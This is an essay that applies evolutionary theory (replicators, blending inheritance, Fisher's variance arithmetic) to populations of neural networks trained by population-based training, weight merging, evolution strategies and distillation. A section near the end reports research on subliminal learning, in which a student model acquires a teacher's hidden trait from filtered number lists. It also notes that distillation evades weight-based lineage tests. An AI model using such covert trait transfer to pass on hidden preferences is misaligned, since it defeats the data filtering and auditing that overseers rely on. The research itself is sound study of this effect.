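Dawkins's account of genes in *The Selfish Gene* explains why. He describes a gene as competing with its alleles, the alternative versions that could occupy the same place on a chromosome, and selection makes one version more common at the expense of another. In the herd of deer, the genes for having four legs are essential to running, but selection for speed can't spread them because every deer already has them. The Price equation leads to the same conclusion, because its selection term is zero for any trait that is identical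 in every member.

The number of physical copies of the base makes no difference either. Xu and colleagues ran their eight members on eight machines, each of which needed its own copy, while *PopuLoRA*'s adapters could share one. The base did not compete with another base in either case. It is a fixed part of the environment in which the adapters compete, and it affects which of them succeed, because an adapter is a set of corrections to a particular model's weights and would be of little use on another model.

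Selection could act on bases if a population contained more than one. Suppose four members used base X and four used base Y, and the software copied the base together with the adapter. If two members using Y fell behind and were replaced by copies of members using X, the number using X would rise from four to six. Neither project put different bases in the same population, although Xu and colleagues used a base with four billion weights for most of their tasks and one with nine billion for others.

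Outside the run, a base model does have rivals, because a developer starting a project can choose from many. Developers are more likely to pick a base on which earlier adapters worked well. That base then gets more copies and more descendants, while the others may sit unused. In this wider population the base is a replicator under selection, and people make the choice. This selection is slow, because eight machines running for 66 hours can yield a great deal of information about adapters but only one result for the base.

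## What happens to the replicator when weights are averaged

So far, each new set of weights has come from a single parent, even where the hyperparameters came from two. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, often by averaging them. Borghi and colleagues present it as an extension of population-based training, in which the software recombines networks instead of overwriting one with another. If one parent has a weight of 0.2 and the other has 0.6 in the same position, an equal average gives the child 0.4. A child with billions of weights may not share a single value with either parent. It clearly inherits something, since it can have skills from both, but a replicator has to leave copies of itself, and it is hard to identify anything that has been copied.

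### Blending inheritance

Nineteenth-century biologists had much the same problem with animals. Many, including Darwin, assumed that offspring are roughly an average of their parents, a theory now called blending inheritance. This poses a problem for natural selection, because a useful new trait would be weaker in the offspring each time its bearer mated with an ordinary animal.

The engineer Fleeming Jenkin quantified the difficulty in *The Origin of Species*, an 1867 review of Darwin's book. Suppose a million animals are born, ten thousand survive to breed, and one of the million has twice the usual chance of surviving. That animal still has a 49 in 50 chance of dying before it breeds. If it does breed, its offspring will be intermediate between it and the average, so they will have half its advantage. The advantage falls to a quarter in the next generation and an eighth in the one after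 that, and eventually becomes too small to matter.

Jenkin admitted that if every descendant kept the new trait at full strength, the favoured animal's descendants would probably replace all the others, and that this would follow "from mere mathematics". He thought such inheritance was contrary to ordinary experience, but it occurs when population-based training overwrites D with A, because the copy has all of A's weights and none of D's.

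In 1930, R. A. Fisher worked out how fast blending reduces variation. If two parents differ from the population's average by *x* and *y*, their child differs from it by (*x* + *y*)/2, and the square of this is (*x*² + 2*xy* + *y*²)/4. When parents pair at random, *xy* averages zero, while *x*² and *y*² each average the population's variance, *V*. The children's variance is therefore *V*/2, and after ten generations less than a thousandth of the original variance is left. Pairing similar parents slows the loss but doesn't stop it. If the correlation between mates is *r*, each generation has (1 + *r*)/2 of the previous generation's variance, so a correlation of one half leaves three quarters.

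Genes avoid this loss. The child of a tall parent and a short one may be of medium height, but it carries intact genes from both and can pass on either version. Two medium parents can therefore have a tall child, whereas under blending all their children would be medium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes Dawkins as saying that the effects of genes blend while a body develops, but replicators do not blend when they replicate.

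Chance still removes variation from a population with genes, but slowly. Fisher calculated that *n* animals breeding at random lose half their variance in about 1.4*n* generations. An animal has two copies of each gene but a network has only one of each weight, so the equivalent figure for networks is about 0.7*n*. Twenty networks that passed on their weights intact would take around 14 generations to lose half their variance, which averaging does in one.

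Fisher argued that blending inheritance would need an absurd amount of mutation. Half of the variance would have to be new in every generation, which would make almost every animal a mutant. In a population of neural networks, it is normal for almost every member to be a mutant, because gradient descent changes nearly every weight. If the population has a variance of 16 and training adds 8 units between merges, each merge halves the variance to 8 and training restores it to 16. So blending need not end evolution among networks that keep training, although most of the variation at any moment will be recent.

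### When two networks can be averaged

Averaging can also destroy an ability that both parents have, even if they behave identically. Suppose a network returns whatever number it receives, using two units between its input and its output. Each unit multiplies the input by a weight and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The input weights and the output weights are both (1, −1). If the input is 3, the first unit gives 3 and the second gives 0, so the output is 3. If the input is −3, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 3, which its output weight turns into −3.

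Swapping the two units changes both pairs of weights to (−1, 1). The order in which a network adds up its units makes no difference, so the swapped network also returns its input. But averaging the two networks' weights gives all zeros, so the averaged network always outputs zero. Unequal mixtures also give the wrong output. If a fraction *t* of the mixture comes from the swapped network, the output is (1 − 2*t*)² times the input. This falls to a quarter of the correct value at *t* = 0.25 and to zero at *t* = 0.5, then rises again.

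Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the error stays low at every point on the straight line between their weights. The twins do not have it, but they would if we first reordered the units of one to match the other. Researchers have written programs that realign larger networks by matching units that do similar jobs. These programs can't try every order, because even ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Networks that trained separately also may not have matching units at all.

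Shared ancestry makes averaging much easier. Models fine-tuned from one base start with their units in the same order, and short training usually leaves each unit with roughly the same function. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, say that weight merging is confined to fine-tuned descendants of the same base model. Which models can merge therefore depends largely on ancestry, although the exploit step doesn't take it into account. A model and its recent copy should average well, but averaging two founders of a population-based training run would probably fail, as it does for the twins, because their random weights are unrelated.

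Too much separate training can leave networks unable to merge well. Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025) suggest in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* that networks which evolve by merging are under pressure to stay compatible, because one that drifts too far no longer produces viable offspring and its line dies out. They also think a population could split into species, each able to merge only within itself. Both ideas are plausible, but the project tested neither.

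Adapters have a further symmetry. Reversing the sign of every number in both of an adapter's matrices, *B* and *A*, leaves their product *BA* unchanged. Averaging an adapter with its sign-reversed copy, one matrix at a time, again gives all zeros.

### How an average can beat its parents

Jaderberg and colleagues' two-weight problem shows how merging can raise the score, which is 1.2 minus the sum of the squared weights. Two models start at (0.9, 0.9), and one ends at (0, 0.9) and the other at (0.9, 0). Each scores 0.39, so selection favors neither, and copying one over the other would discard half of what the pair had learned. Averaging their weights gives (0.45, 0.45), which scores 0.795.

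We can do better still by adding both models' changes to the starting weights, (0.9, 0.9). The first model changed the weights by (−0.9, 0) and the second by (0, −0.9), so the result is (0, 0), the best possible answer, with a score of 1.2. This works only because the models changed different weights. If both had reduced the first weight by 0.9, adding their changes would take it to −0.9, and the score would be no better than at the start.

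Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues popularised simple averaging in 2022 with "model soups". They fine-tuned several image classifiers from the same base with different hyperparameters and averaged their weights, which often gave a better classifier than the best single one. One proposed explanation is that the average tends to lie in a flat region, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the error, and networks in such regions often perform better on unfamiliar data. A soup has no further generations, so any variation lost in averaging has no consequences.

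In 2023, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues introduced Population Parameter Averaging, a version that continues averaging during training. Several networks train on differently ordered and altered data, and the software repeatedly moves each one slightly toward the population's average weights. If each move closed 1% of the distance, 69 moves without any training would halve the differences between networks. Training keeps creating new differences, so the networks can stay distinct while remaining similar enough to average. No network replaces another, and they all contribute to the average regardless of their scores.

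### Searching for a recipe

Akiba and colleagues used selection to decide how to mix the parents. They wanted a language model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese, so they started with one Japanese model and two English mathematics models. All three descended from Mistral-7B, a base model with about seven billion weights. On a test of 250 questions in Japanese, the parents scored 9.6%, 18.4% and 30.0%.

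The software worked with each parent's task vector. *Model Merging to Evolution* (2026) defines this as the difference between a model's weights and those of the common base, *τ*ᵢ = *θ*ᵢ − *θ*_base. In its simplest form, merging adds these differences to the base in chosen proportions:

*θ*_new = *θ*_base + Σ *λ*ᵢ*τ*ᵢ

The recipe had two settings for each parent, one for its weighting and one for how many of its changes to keep. The software tried 1,000 recipes, using each to merge the same three parents and scoring the result on 1,069 Japanese mathematics questions separate from the test. The best merged model scored 52.0% on the test. The same merging method with standard settings scored 35.2%, so much of the gain came from searching for the recipe. Akiba and colleagues also fine-tuned single parents on the 1,069 questions, and the best of these models scored 43.2%.

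In each of the search's 1,000 rounds, the software copied the three original weight sets, mixed them in new proportions and scored the result. No merged model was the parent of another, so the merged models are vehicles that pass on no weights, and only the mixing proportions changed from one round to the next.

The weightings in the winning recipe added up to nearly 2, whereas those in an ordinary average add up to 1. This difference changes the result of Fisher's calculation. If two unrelated task vectors each have variance *V* and both get a weighting of *λ*, their children have variance 2*λ*²*V*. Half the variance is lost when *λ* is 0.5, as in blending, but the variance stays the same when *λ* is about 0.71 and doubles when *λ* is 1. Merging by adding task vectors therefore need not make a population more uniform, though it can push some weights too far.

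Newer methods also avoid averaging changes that conflict. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, counts this among the main trends in the field. If one parent raised a weight by 0.3 and another lowered it by 0.1, plain averaging would raise it by 0.1 in the child. TIES first discards each parent's smallest changes. For each weight, it then finds which direction has the larger total change and averages only the changes in that direction, so here the child would get 0.3. A companion method, DARE, randomly discards a fraction *p* of each parent's changes and divides the rest by 1 − *p*. If *p* is 0.9, it multiplies the remaining changes by ten.

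Both methods make merging a little more like genetic inheritance. When DARE discards 90% of the changes from each of two parents, both keep a change at only 1% of positions, while exactly one keeps a change at 18%. About 95% of the child's altered weights therefore get their change from one parent alone. That change is ten times its original size, so it is neither an exact copy nor an average. The comparison is weaker when a merging recipe keeps more of the parents' changes, and the recipe that Akiba and colleagues found kept a large share of the Japanese model's.

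More recent work has mostly made the search more effective or reduced the computing it needs. *Model Merging* (2026) describes MERGE³, which combined a strong mathematics model with models for three languages and was 10–20% more accurate in each language than standard merging. To save computing, MERGE³ estimates a merged model's performance by assuming that the model's ability is a linear combination of its parents' abilities. *EvoGM* (2026) reports that, in runs with several random seeds on a model with 1.5 billion weights, EvoGM did significantly better on average than two earlier methods, PSO-Merging and Model Swarms.

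### Populations that breed by merging

A merged model can also become a parent. *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called GENOME that treats a language model's weights as its genes. It starts with ten adapters for the same two-billion-weight base model, each trained on a different kind of material, and mixes them at random to create a population of ten.

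In each of ten rounds, the software picks pairs of parents, favouring those with high scores, and creates a child from each pair by averaging their weights in proportion to their scores. For example, parents that score 60 and 40 contribute 60% and 40%. The software also makes small random changes to some models. It scores models on 200 sample questions, keeps the best ones unaltered and fills the other places by a draw that favours high scores.

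These "genes" blend, despite the name. Children that are 60% one parent and 40% the other have 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the parents' variance, close to Fisher's half. The population as a whole loses variance more slowly, because the crossover rate is only 0.3 and the best models survive as exact copies. If the software averages the two matrices of each adapter separately, the child also gets terms that neither parent had. In an equal mixture, the correction is (*B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₁*A*₂ + *B*₂*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂)/4, and the two middle terms multiply one parent's matrix by the other's.

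GENOME scored 49.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 40.8% for the best original adapter. On DROP, which tests reasoning about a passage of text, it scored 35.3%, compared with 30.4% for the best original adapter. An extended version scored 47.1% on DROP, mainly because it combined the answers of the three best models; without that step it scored 37.0%.

Merging between rounds made less difference than selection. Removing merging from the extended version lowered scores by 2–5% on three sets of tasks, while choosing survivors at random lowered them by 12–18%. This comparison probably understates the value of merging, because the starting population already consisted of mixtures.

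Abrantes and colleagues did more to prevent the loss of variety in their own method, M2N2. It keeps an archive of models, picks two as parents and merges them, and adds the child only if it outperforms the worst model in the archive. M2N2 divides the credit for each training example among the models that get it right. If ten models answer a question correctly, each gets a tenth of a point, but if only one does, it gets the whole point. M2N2 is also more likely to pick a second parent that does well where the first does badly.

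The result of one of their experiments resembled Fisher's prediction. They evolved small networks to recognise handwritten digits, starting from random weights and without gradient descent. An ordinary genetic algorithm did better with merging than without it at first, but then settled on a worse solution. Its population lost variety quickly, and merging increased the loss. M2N2 kept more useful variety and ended with much higher accuracy. Selection also reduces variety, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of blending. But the early gain and later stall are what we would expect if merging used up variation faster than random mutation replaced it.

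M2N2 also merged two language models with seven billion weights each, one specialized in mathematics and the other good at tasks such as shopping on a simulated website.

| Model | Mathematics | Shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Shopping specialist | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
| M2N2 without split points | 34.3 | 88.0 | 61.2 |
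| Ordinary genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |

The merged model's mathematics score is almost exactly midway between its parents' scores, as blending inheritance would suggest. But its shopping score is only two points below the better parent's, so averaging weights doesn't necessarily average skills. A similar effect in biology is dominance, where an animal with two different versions of a gene looks almost the same as one with two copies of the dominant version. The merged model is still much worse at mathematics than the specialist, which can't be seen from the average score.

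### Taking segments whole

M2N2 lists the weights of two parent networks in order, picks a random split point, and averages the weights in proportions that reverse at that point. One parent might contribute 90% of the mixture before the split and 10% after it. If the proportions were 100% and 0%, the child would have one parent's exact weights before the split and the other's after it, as in crossover between chromosomes.

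In the language-model experiment, removing the split points lowered the average score from 63.5 to 61.2. This is modest evidence that they help, because each average comes from three runs and the scores without split points had a standard deviation of 1.3. Split points were crucial when Abrantes and colleagues merged two networks that had each learned half of the ten digits, but made little difference when the networks started from random weights. Perhaps a network must learn something before it has useful parts to keep together.

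If a program swaps whole segments, the replicator shrinks from the full weight set to the segment, just as recombination in a sexual species makes it smaller than the genome. Suppose a network has 32 layers of equal size and every merge makes one cut at a random point. The chance that a cut falls inside a particular layer is 1 in 32, so a layer has a 73% chance of staying intact through ten merges. Half the network has only a 0.1% chance. By Williams's test, a single layer could easily last long enough for selection to act on it, but half a network could not.

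M2N2 usually falls between the two cases. Even a segment that no cut divides can change, because M2N2 blends it with the corresponding segment of the other parent. It blends along an arc rather than a straight line. The ordinary average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which is shorter than either, while the midpoint of the arc is about (0.71, 0.71), which is the same length as both. Blending along an arc does little to preserve variation among closely related models. Two fine-tuned copies of one base have weights that point in nearly the same direction, so the arc between them is almost a straight line.

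*Sparsity-Aware Evolution for Model Merging* (2026) builds on M2N2 and also merges models layer by layer. It pairs models in the population at random, as in Fisher's calculation, and each pair produces one child. Selection depends on the child's performance and its sparsity, roughly how many of its weights are zero.

Akiba and colleagues' second method leaves every layer intact. It searches for a path through the layers of two models, so that a word might pass through several layers of one model, then one from the other, then back to the first. They compared their weight mixing to blending red and blue into purple, whereas in this method the red and blue layers stay separate. With 64 layers in all and up to three uses of each, the search had 192 places, each switched on or off, which gave 2¹⁹² possible paths.

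Here each layer is a replicator in the strict sense, because the software copies its weights exactly. If a layer helps, more of the 128 candidates in each generation should include it. A layer can appear more than once in the same model, as a gene can in a genome. In a new model, a layer may receive signals unlike those it received in its original network, so the search also optimized how much to scale the signal at each jump between layers. Without that scaling, performance fell by more than 20%.

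The stacked model scored 36.4% on the Japanese mathematics test, against 52.0% for the one that mixed weights, even though the stacked model was larger, with about ten billion weights. Stacking the same parents by a standard recipe, with no search, scored zero. Akiba and colleagues made the best model, which scored 55.2%, by stacking layers from the merged model and the Japanese one. Copying layers exactly therefore did not guarantee a good child, and mixing weights worked better when the parents were closely related. Stacking, however, does not require the parents to share a base.

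For image generators, Abrantes and colleagues merged the attention layers, which relate different parts of an image and its description, separately from the rest of the network. They compare these groups of weights to chromosomes, each with its own split points. The merged model could follow English as well as Japanese descriptions, although selection used only Japanese ones. It inherited the English ability with its parents' weights, much as a harmless gene can spread because it is linked to a useful one.

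### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy is close to the most extreme form of blending. The algorithm has one set of weights, called the centre. In each round it makes many copies of the centre, adds different random changes to each, scores them, combines the results into a new centre, and discards every copy. Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2017 that this method could train neural networks to play games.

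If *θ* is the centre, *ε*ᵢ is the random change to copy *i* and *F*ᵢ is its score, the standard update is

*θ*_new = *θ* + (*η*/*nσ*) Σ *F*ᵢ*ε*ᵢ

Here *n* is the number of copies, *η* is the learning rate, and *σ* sets the size of the random changes, so that copy *i* has the weights *θ* + *σε*ᵢ. If a network has one weight, currently 2, with *σ* = 1 and *η* = 0.1, two copies might have weights of 3 and 1 and score 70 and 60. The sum is then 70 × 1 + 60 × (−1) = 10. Dividing by *n* gives 5, and multiplying by the learning rate gives 0.5, so the new centre is 2.5, a weight that neither copy had and that has not yet been scored.

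The copy that scored 60 is also a parent, because its score affects where the centre moves. The result depends on the gap between the scores, so the worse this copy does, the further the centre moves away from it. An animal that dies young doesn't influence the next generation in this way. The extended version of GENOME has a similar step that moves models toward the best in the population and away from the worst.

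The interactors are easy to identify, because each copy runs and is scored as a whole. The replicator is harder to identify, because the centre is copied *n* times but every copy differs from it, none survives, and the centre itself moves after each round. Copies with high scores don't leave more descendants, since each round produces only one, the new centre. It may be better to regard the algorithm as one network that learns by testing small changes. On average, the update follows the slope of the score, smoothed over the spread of copies, so it is a form of gradient ascent that doesn't require computing gradients.

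CMA-ES, the search method behind Akiba and colleagues' recipes, belongs to the same family. It moves its centre toward a weighted average of the best candidates and also learns which numbers should change together. This makes it powerful for a few settings but slow for whole networks, because its computation grows with the cube of the number of weights. On Abrantes and colleagues' digit networks, which had only 19,210 weights, ten runs of CMA-ES took about 15 hours, compared with about one hour for each method that used merging.

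The simpler update doesn't have this drawback. In 2025, Xin Qiu and colleagues used it to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters, with only about 30 copies in each round. A network of that size may therefore improve through repeated copying and scoring even though every copy is discarded after it is scored.

### What could still be the replicator

The recipe could be a replicator in an algorithm that bred recipes by copying them, but CMA-ES, M2N2 and GENOME don't do that. Selection did act on recipes in Akiba and colleagues' experiment, where the parents stayed the same and a better recipe added 17 points, but CMA-ES blends the best recipes and draws new ones around the result. M2N2 draws its proportions and split points at random for each child and never passes them on, and GENOME calculates its proportions from the parents' scores.

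The task vector is a better candidate, because it can replicate when a program adds it to the base at full strength. The child then contains everything the parent learned, and anyone who has kept the vector can subtract it again. This resembles the list of random seeds in Such and colleagues' algorithm, where each mutation stays the same in every descendant. Ordinary averaging dilutes the vector like any other set of numbers, as in Jenkin's dwindling advantage. If the other models in each average carry nothing similar, it shrinks to a half in the child, a quarter in the grandchild and less than a thousandth after ten generations. Nobody can tell from the child's weights alone what each parent contributed, since a total change of 7 could be 3 + 4 or 5 + 2.

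The last option, which fits averaging best, is to give up the replicator and rely on heritability, as Lewontin's account of selection allows. If a trait blends perfectly, each child's value equals the average of its parents' values. The slope relating children to that average is then 1, so selection works at full strength without any copying.

Under blending, selection can't keep raising the population's average for long without new variation. Suppose the parents' average is one standard deviation above the population's in each round. If the variance starts at 16, the standard deviation is 4, so the first round raises the average by 4. Blending then halves the variance each round, and the next three rounds add 2.8, 2 and 1.4. The total gain never reaches 13.7, however many rounds follow. If the variance had stayed at 16, ten rounds would have added 40. Selection also removes variance, so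 the true limit under blending is lower than 13.7.

Fisher's contrast between genes and blending therefore still applies, but to how long selection can continue rather than whether it can happen. Training between merges gives a population a steady supply of new differences. In the language-model experiments, M2N2 made no random changes and GENOME made only small ones, so nearly all the variation came from the training of the original specialists. The search could use up that variation but add little to it.

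## How distillation passes traits between lineages

Merging requires the parents' weights and usually a base model that the parents share, but distillation requires neither. In distillation, one model, the teacher, supplies examples of behaviour, and another, the student, trains until it behaves similarly. The student can have a different number of layers, different starting weights and a different developer.

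### Learning from outputs

In hard-label distillation, someone gives the teacher a set of prompts, saves its answers, and trains the student by gradient descent to make those answers more likely. Soft-label distillation gives the student more to learn from, because it uses the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next word, including the ones it didn't pick. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used a form in which the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities for it. At each position, the student's error is

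Σ *p*ₛ log(*p*ₛ/*p*ₜ),

where *p*ₛ and *p*ₜ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for a word, and the sum covers all words. If the student gives two words 50% each and the teacher gives them 60% and 40%, the error is about 0.02. It is zero only when the two models agree. The teacher's weights affect the student only through *p*ₜ.

One model can match another's behaviour without matching its weights. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) developed a test that uses only the weights of two networks to assess whether they share ancestry. Fine-tuned descendants score near 1. Students that learned from a teacher but started from fresh weights score near zero, as independent networks do. Thakur and Khoury count such a student as unrelated to its teacher, even if it imitates the teacher's outputs perfectly.

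Distillation resembles a young bird learning its song from an adult. Nothing from the adult's brain enters the young bird's, and the two may store the song differently. In gene exchange between unrelated bacteria, by contrast, a piece of DNA passes from one cell into another, and the recipient copies it when it divides. The nearest equivalent for neural networks is to take a layer from one model and put it in another. The contrast is a little weaker for computer files, since no matter moves in either case, but a transplanted layer keeps its exact weights, whereas a distilled student has to learn its own during training.

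### Generations with different architectures

Population-based training copies whole sets of weights, so its networks normally all need the same shape. *Bayesian Generational Population-Based Training* (Wan, Lu and colleagues, 2022) uses distillation to get around this. Its population has eight agents that learn to control simulated robots. The search covers nine training hyperparameters and six architecture settings, such as network width and depth.

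Within a generation, the software overwrites the worst agent with a copy of the best, including its architecture. One or two architectures usually fill the population by the end. When scores stop improving, the software starts a new generation. It proposes new architectures, some at random and some from a statistical model of how earlier ones performed, and trains these new networks with the best old agent as their teacher. Their training error is

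*L* + 5 × KL(old policy, new policy).

Here *L* is the usual error for learning by trial and error, a policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and KL measures how far the new policy's probabilities are from the old one's, much like the sum above. The factor starts at 5 and shrinks steadily to zero, so a new agent learns mostly by imitation at first and only from its own results by the end.

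Each agent also has a second network that estimates future reward. Wan and colleagues did not distill these estimates because they found them less informative. A new agent therefore inherits its predecessor's way of acting but has to learn for itself how to estimate future reward.

Wan and colleagues compared the full method with a version that kept one standard architecture and did no distillation. The full method averaged higher on five of seven tasks. The largest gain was on HalfCheetah, from 9,483 to 13,450, while on Humanoid the score fell from 10,359 to 9,171. The comparison removes both architecture search and distillation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of distillation. The fresh weights may also have helped. Wan and colleagues think ordinary population-based training copies mediocre early behaviour too readily, and that restarting the networks keeps the population from getting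 stuck there. Distillation was also sometimes unstable, so they started with more than eight students and dropped the weaker ones along the way.

When a new generation begins, every line of weights in the population ends and only the behaviour continues, often in a network of a different size. On the Ant task, the best agents' networks grew wider as training went on, although large networks of this kind are hard to train from scratch. Selection among the old weights still affects later agents because it determines which agent becomes the teacher.

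### A liking for wolves, learned from numbers

In Wan and colleagues' work, the student models learn the skill that their teacher demonstrates. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also pick up a trait that its training data does not appear to contain. They called this subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights. They instructed the teacher to love a particular animal, had it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and filtered out any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. The student was the same base model without the instruction. They trained an adapter for it on 10,000 of the remaining answers, then asked it 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each. When the animal was a wolf, the share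 of answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%, depending on the size of the adapter.

Cloud and colleagues did not find this transfer between models with independent starting weights. Tang and colleagues ran a finer test using versions of Pythia, a small language model, that differed in their random starting weights, the order of their original training data, or both. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

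| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Some transfer occurred even between models that shared neither, so common descent is not necessary, but it made a very large difference. In a second family, OLMo, the same model again did best, with a median gain of 9.6 points. The other pairings gained 2.1 to 3.4 points, and shared starting weights gave no clear advantage. A remote common ancestor may therefore make little difference if the two models have trained apart for long enough.

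A model with two weights shows how training on numbers could pass on a liking for owls. Suppose both weights start at zero, the model's output on number prompts is their sum, and its liking for owls equals the first weight. Raising the first weight to 1 creates a teacher whose number output is also 1. A student starts from the same base and trains only on the teacher's numbers. Gradient descent raises both weights equally until they add up to 1, so each ends at 0.5 and the student has half the teacher's liking for owls. In a student from another base, that liking might depend on a third weight, which training on numbers would not change.

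Cloud and colleagues gave a more general argument. Let *δ* be a small difference between the teacher's weights and the base it shares with the student, and let *J* be the matrix of how strongly each output on the training prompts responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jδ*. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, one step changes its weights by about *ηJ*ᵀ*Jδ*, where *η* is the learning rate. The dot product of this step with *δ* is *η*|*Jδ*|², which cannot be negative. So the step moves the student toward the teacher or, if *Jδ* is zero, leaves its weights unchanged. If the two models come from different bases, they have different matrices and the argument no longer holds.

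In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that, in larger models, an instruction to love cats acts much like adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's internal signals. They also found that the student's training installs a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it generated the student's training numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Different models represent the same concept with different vectors. OLMo, steered with its own vector for a trait, became worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen produced with the same trait.

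In these experiments, teacher and student are more like siblings than parent and child, because both descend from one base model and the teacher acquires the trait after the two have separated. The trait then reaches the student through the numbers, without any copying of weights, but the student responds strongly only because the two models are so closely related.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In Nief and colleagues' tests, it vanished when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, and the 50.4% fell to 12.9% when they removed the standard instructions that had preceded each prompt in training. Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia when they trained all the weights. With soft labels, they found no consistent advantage for students built from the same model as the teacher, and the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Soft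 labels include probabilities for animal names even where the text mentions none, and removing those names from the calculation greatly reduced the transfer. Ancestry seems to matter most when the student sees only the teacher's finished text.

### What gets replicated

A distilled skill is a replicate by Godfrey-Smith's definition, because the student's behaviour resembles the teacher's and the teacher is responsible for the resemblance. In 1996, Kim Sterelny, Kelly Smith and Michael Dickison sought to extend the idea of a replicator beyond genes, to things like a burrow that successive generations of animals use. Their requirements were stricter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they held that a copy must come from a process whose biological function is to conserve function, and that copies must produce further copies.

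Wan and colleagues' policies meet this standard fairly well, if an engineer's purpose can stand in for a biological function. The software distils a policy to preserve what the agent can do, and the student's policy can become the teacher's in the next generation. A liking for wolves fits the standard less well. The number training is meant to conserve a way of writing numbers, and the filter is meant to remove everything else. The liking is passed on alongside the way of writing numbers, much as a gene can spread by hitchhiking with a useful neighbour.

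We could still call the trait the replicator, ignoring what the process is for, and ask how faithfully it is copied. In the two-weight example, a second student that starts from the base and learns from the first student's numbers also ends at (0.5, 0.5). The liking for owls halves once and then stays the same however long the chain becomes, because each later student fully copies whatever the numbers can transmit. Real training is much noisier. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student often gains traits related to the teacher's, as well as or instead of the teacher's own.

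Critics made a similar objection to memes, the units of culture that Dawkins proposed as replicators in 1976. Memes change far more than genes as they pass from person to person, and some critics thought that nothing was being copied at all. People's versions of a story may be alike because human minds pull it toward the same few forms, which these critics called attractor points. Subliminal learning gives this view some support, because Blank and colleagues found that traits a steering vector could not bring out in the base model also did not pass to students. The data may select among tendencies the student already has, in which case much of the resemblance comes from the student.

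Dawkins thought memes differed from genes chiefly in having no alleles to compete with. A model's favourite animals come closer to having them, because the probabilities of all possible answers to a question must add up to one, so "wolf" can become more likely only if other answers become less likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the lack of alleles wasn't fatal to memes, since life evolved for at least half its history without chromosomes of the kind Dawkins had in mind. Even so, researchers have largely stopped studying culture as a population of memes.

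The data set is a less likely replicator. Anyone can copy the file exactly and train many students on it, but the students don't reproduce it. The particular sequences don't always matter either. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers, then replaced every number in an unbiased model's answers with a random draw from those frequencies. This scrambled data still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo. The numbers are like the sound of a bird's song, the form that the trait takes between one brain and the next. They could also count as part of the teacher's extended phenotype, like a spider's web, although a web helps to multiply the spider's genes, while training a student on the numbers doesn't make the teacher's weights more common.

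The remaining possibility is that distillation involves heritability without a replicator. On Lewontin's account, for a trait to be heritable, students need only resemble their own teachers more than other teachers. These experiments test that unusually well, because the students share a base and a training method and differ only in their teachers. Heritability without a replicator seems the safest description of subliminal learning, though some traits, in some pairs of models, may pass on accurately enough to count as replicators. This description also gives the student two parents, one that supplied its weights and one that supplied its examples. Anyone measuring selection with the Price equation has to decide which of the two to count as the student's parent.

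### Missing links in family trees

Developers often publish models without fully explaining how they made them, so researchers try to reconstruct the models' ancestry. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes two approaches. MoTHer links the models whose weights are closest and infers which came first from the shape of their weight distributions. PhyloLM builds its tree from the similarity of the models' outputs. A tree based on weights cannot show which model was distilled from which. *modelDNA* (2026), which presents another weight-based test, calls distillation "invisible to weight forensics by construction".

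*Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) measured the gap. Spanner gives the distance between two models' weights as an angle, from zero for identical models to about 1.571 for unrelated ones. PhyloLM uses a different scale, so distances are comparable only within a column.

| Pair of models | Median distance by weights | Median distance by outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Student and its base | 0.478 | 0.523 |
| Student and its teacher | 1.568 | 0.987 |
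| The base and the teacher | 1.568 | 0.796 |
| Unrelated, same laboratory | 1.568 | 0.779 |
| Unrelated, different laboratories | 1.568 | 1.159 |

Comparing weights groups the student with its base model and shows no relation to its teacher. Students' outputs are closer to their teachers' than the outputs of unrelated models from different laboratories are to each other, but the base models' outputs were even closer to the teachers' before distillation. With only seven such students and very wide margins of error, these figures don't show that outputs can reveal the link between student and teacher. Comparing outputs also makes unrelated models from the same laboratory look related.

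Distillation can also hide a model's real parent. Llama-3.2-1B was pruned from Llama-3.1-8B and then trained at length by distillation. Spanner gives the pair a value of 1.565, which would indicate that they are unrelated.

A company that suspected a rival of distilling its model could not settle the matter by comparing the two models' weights.

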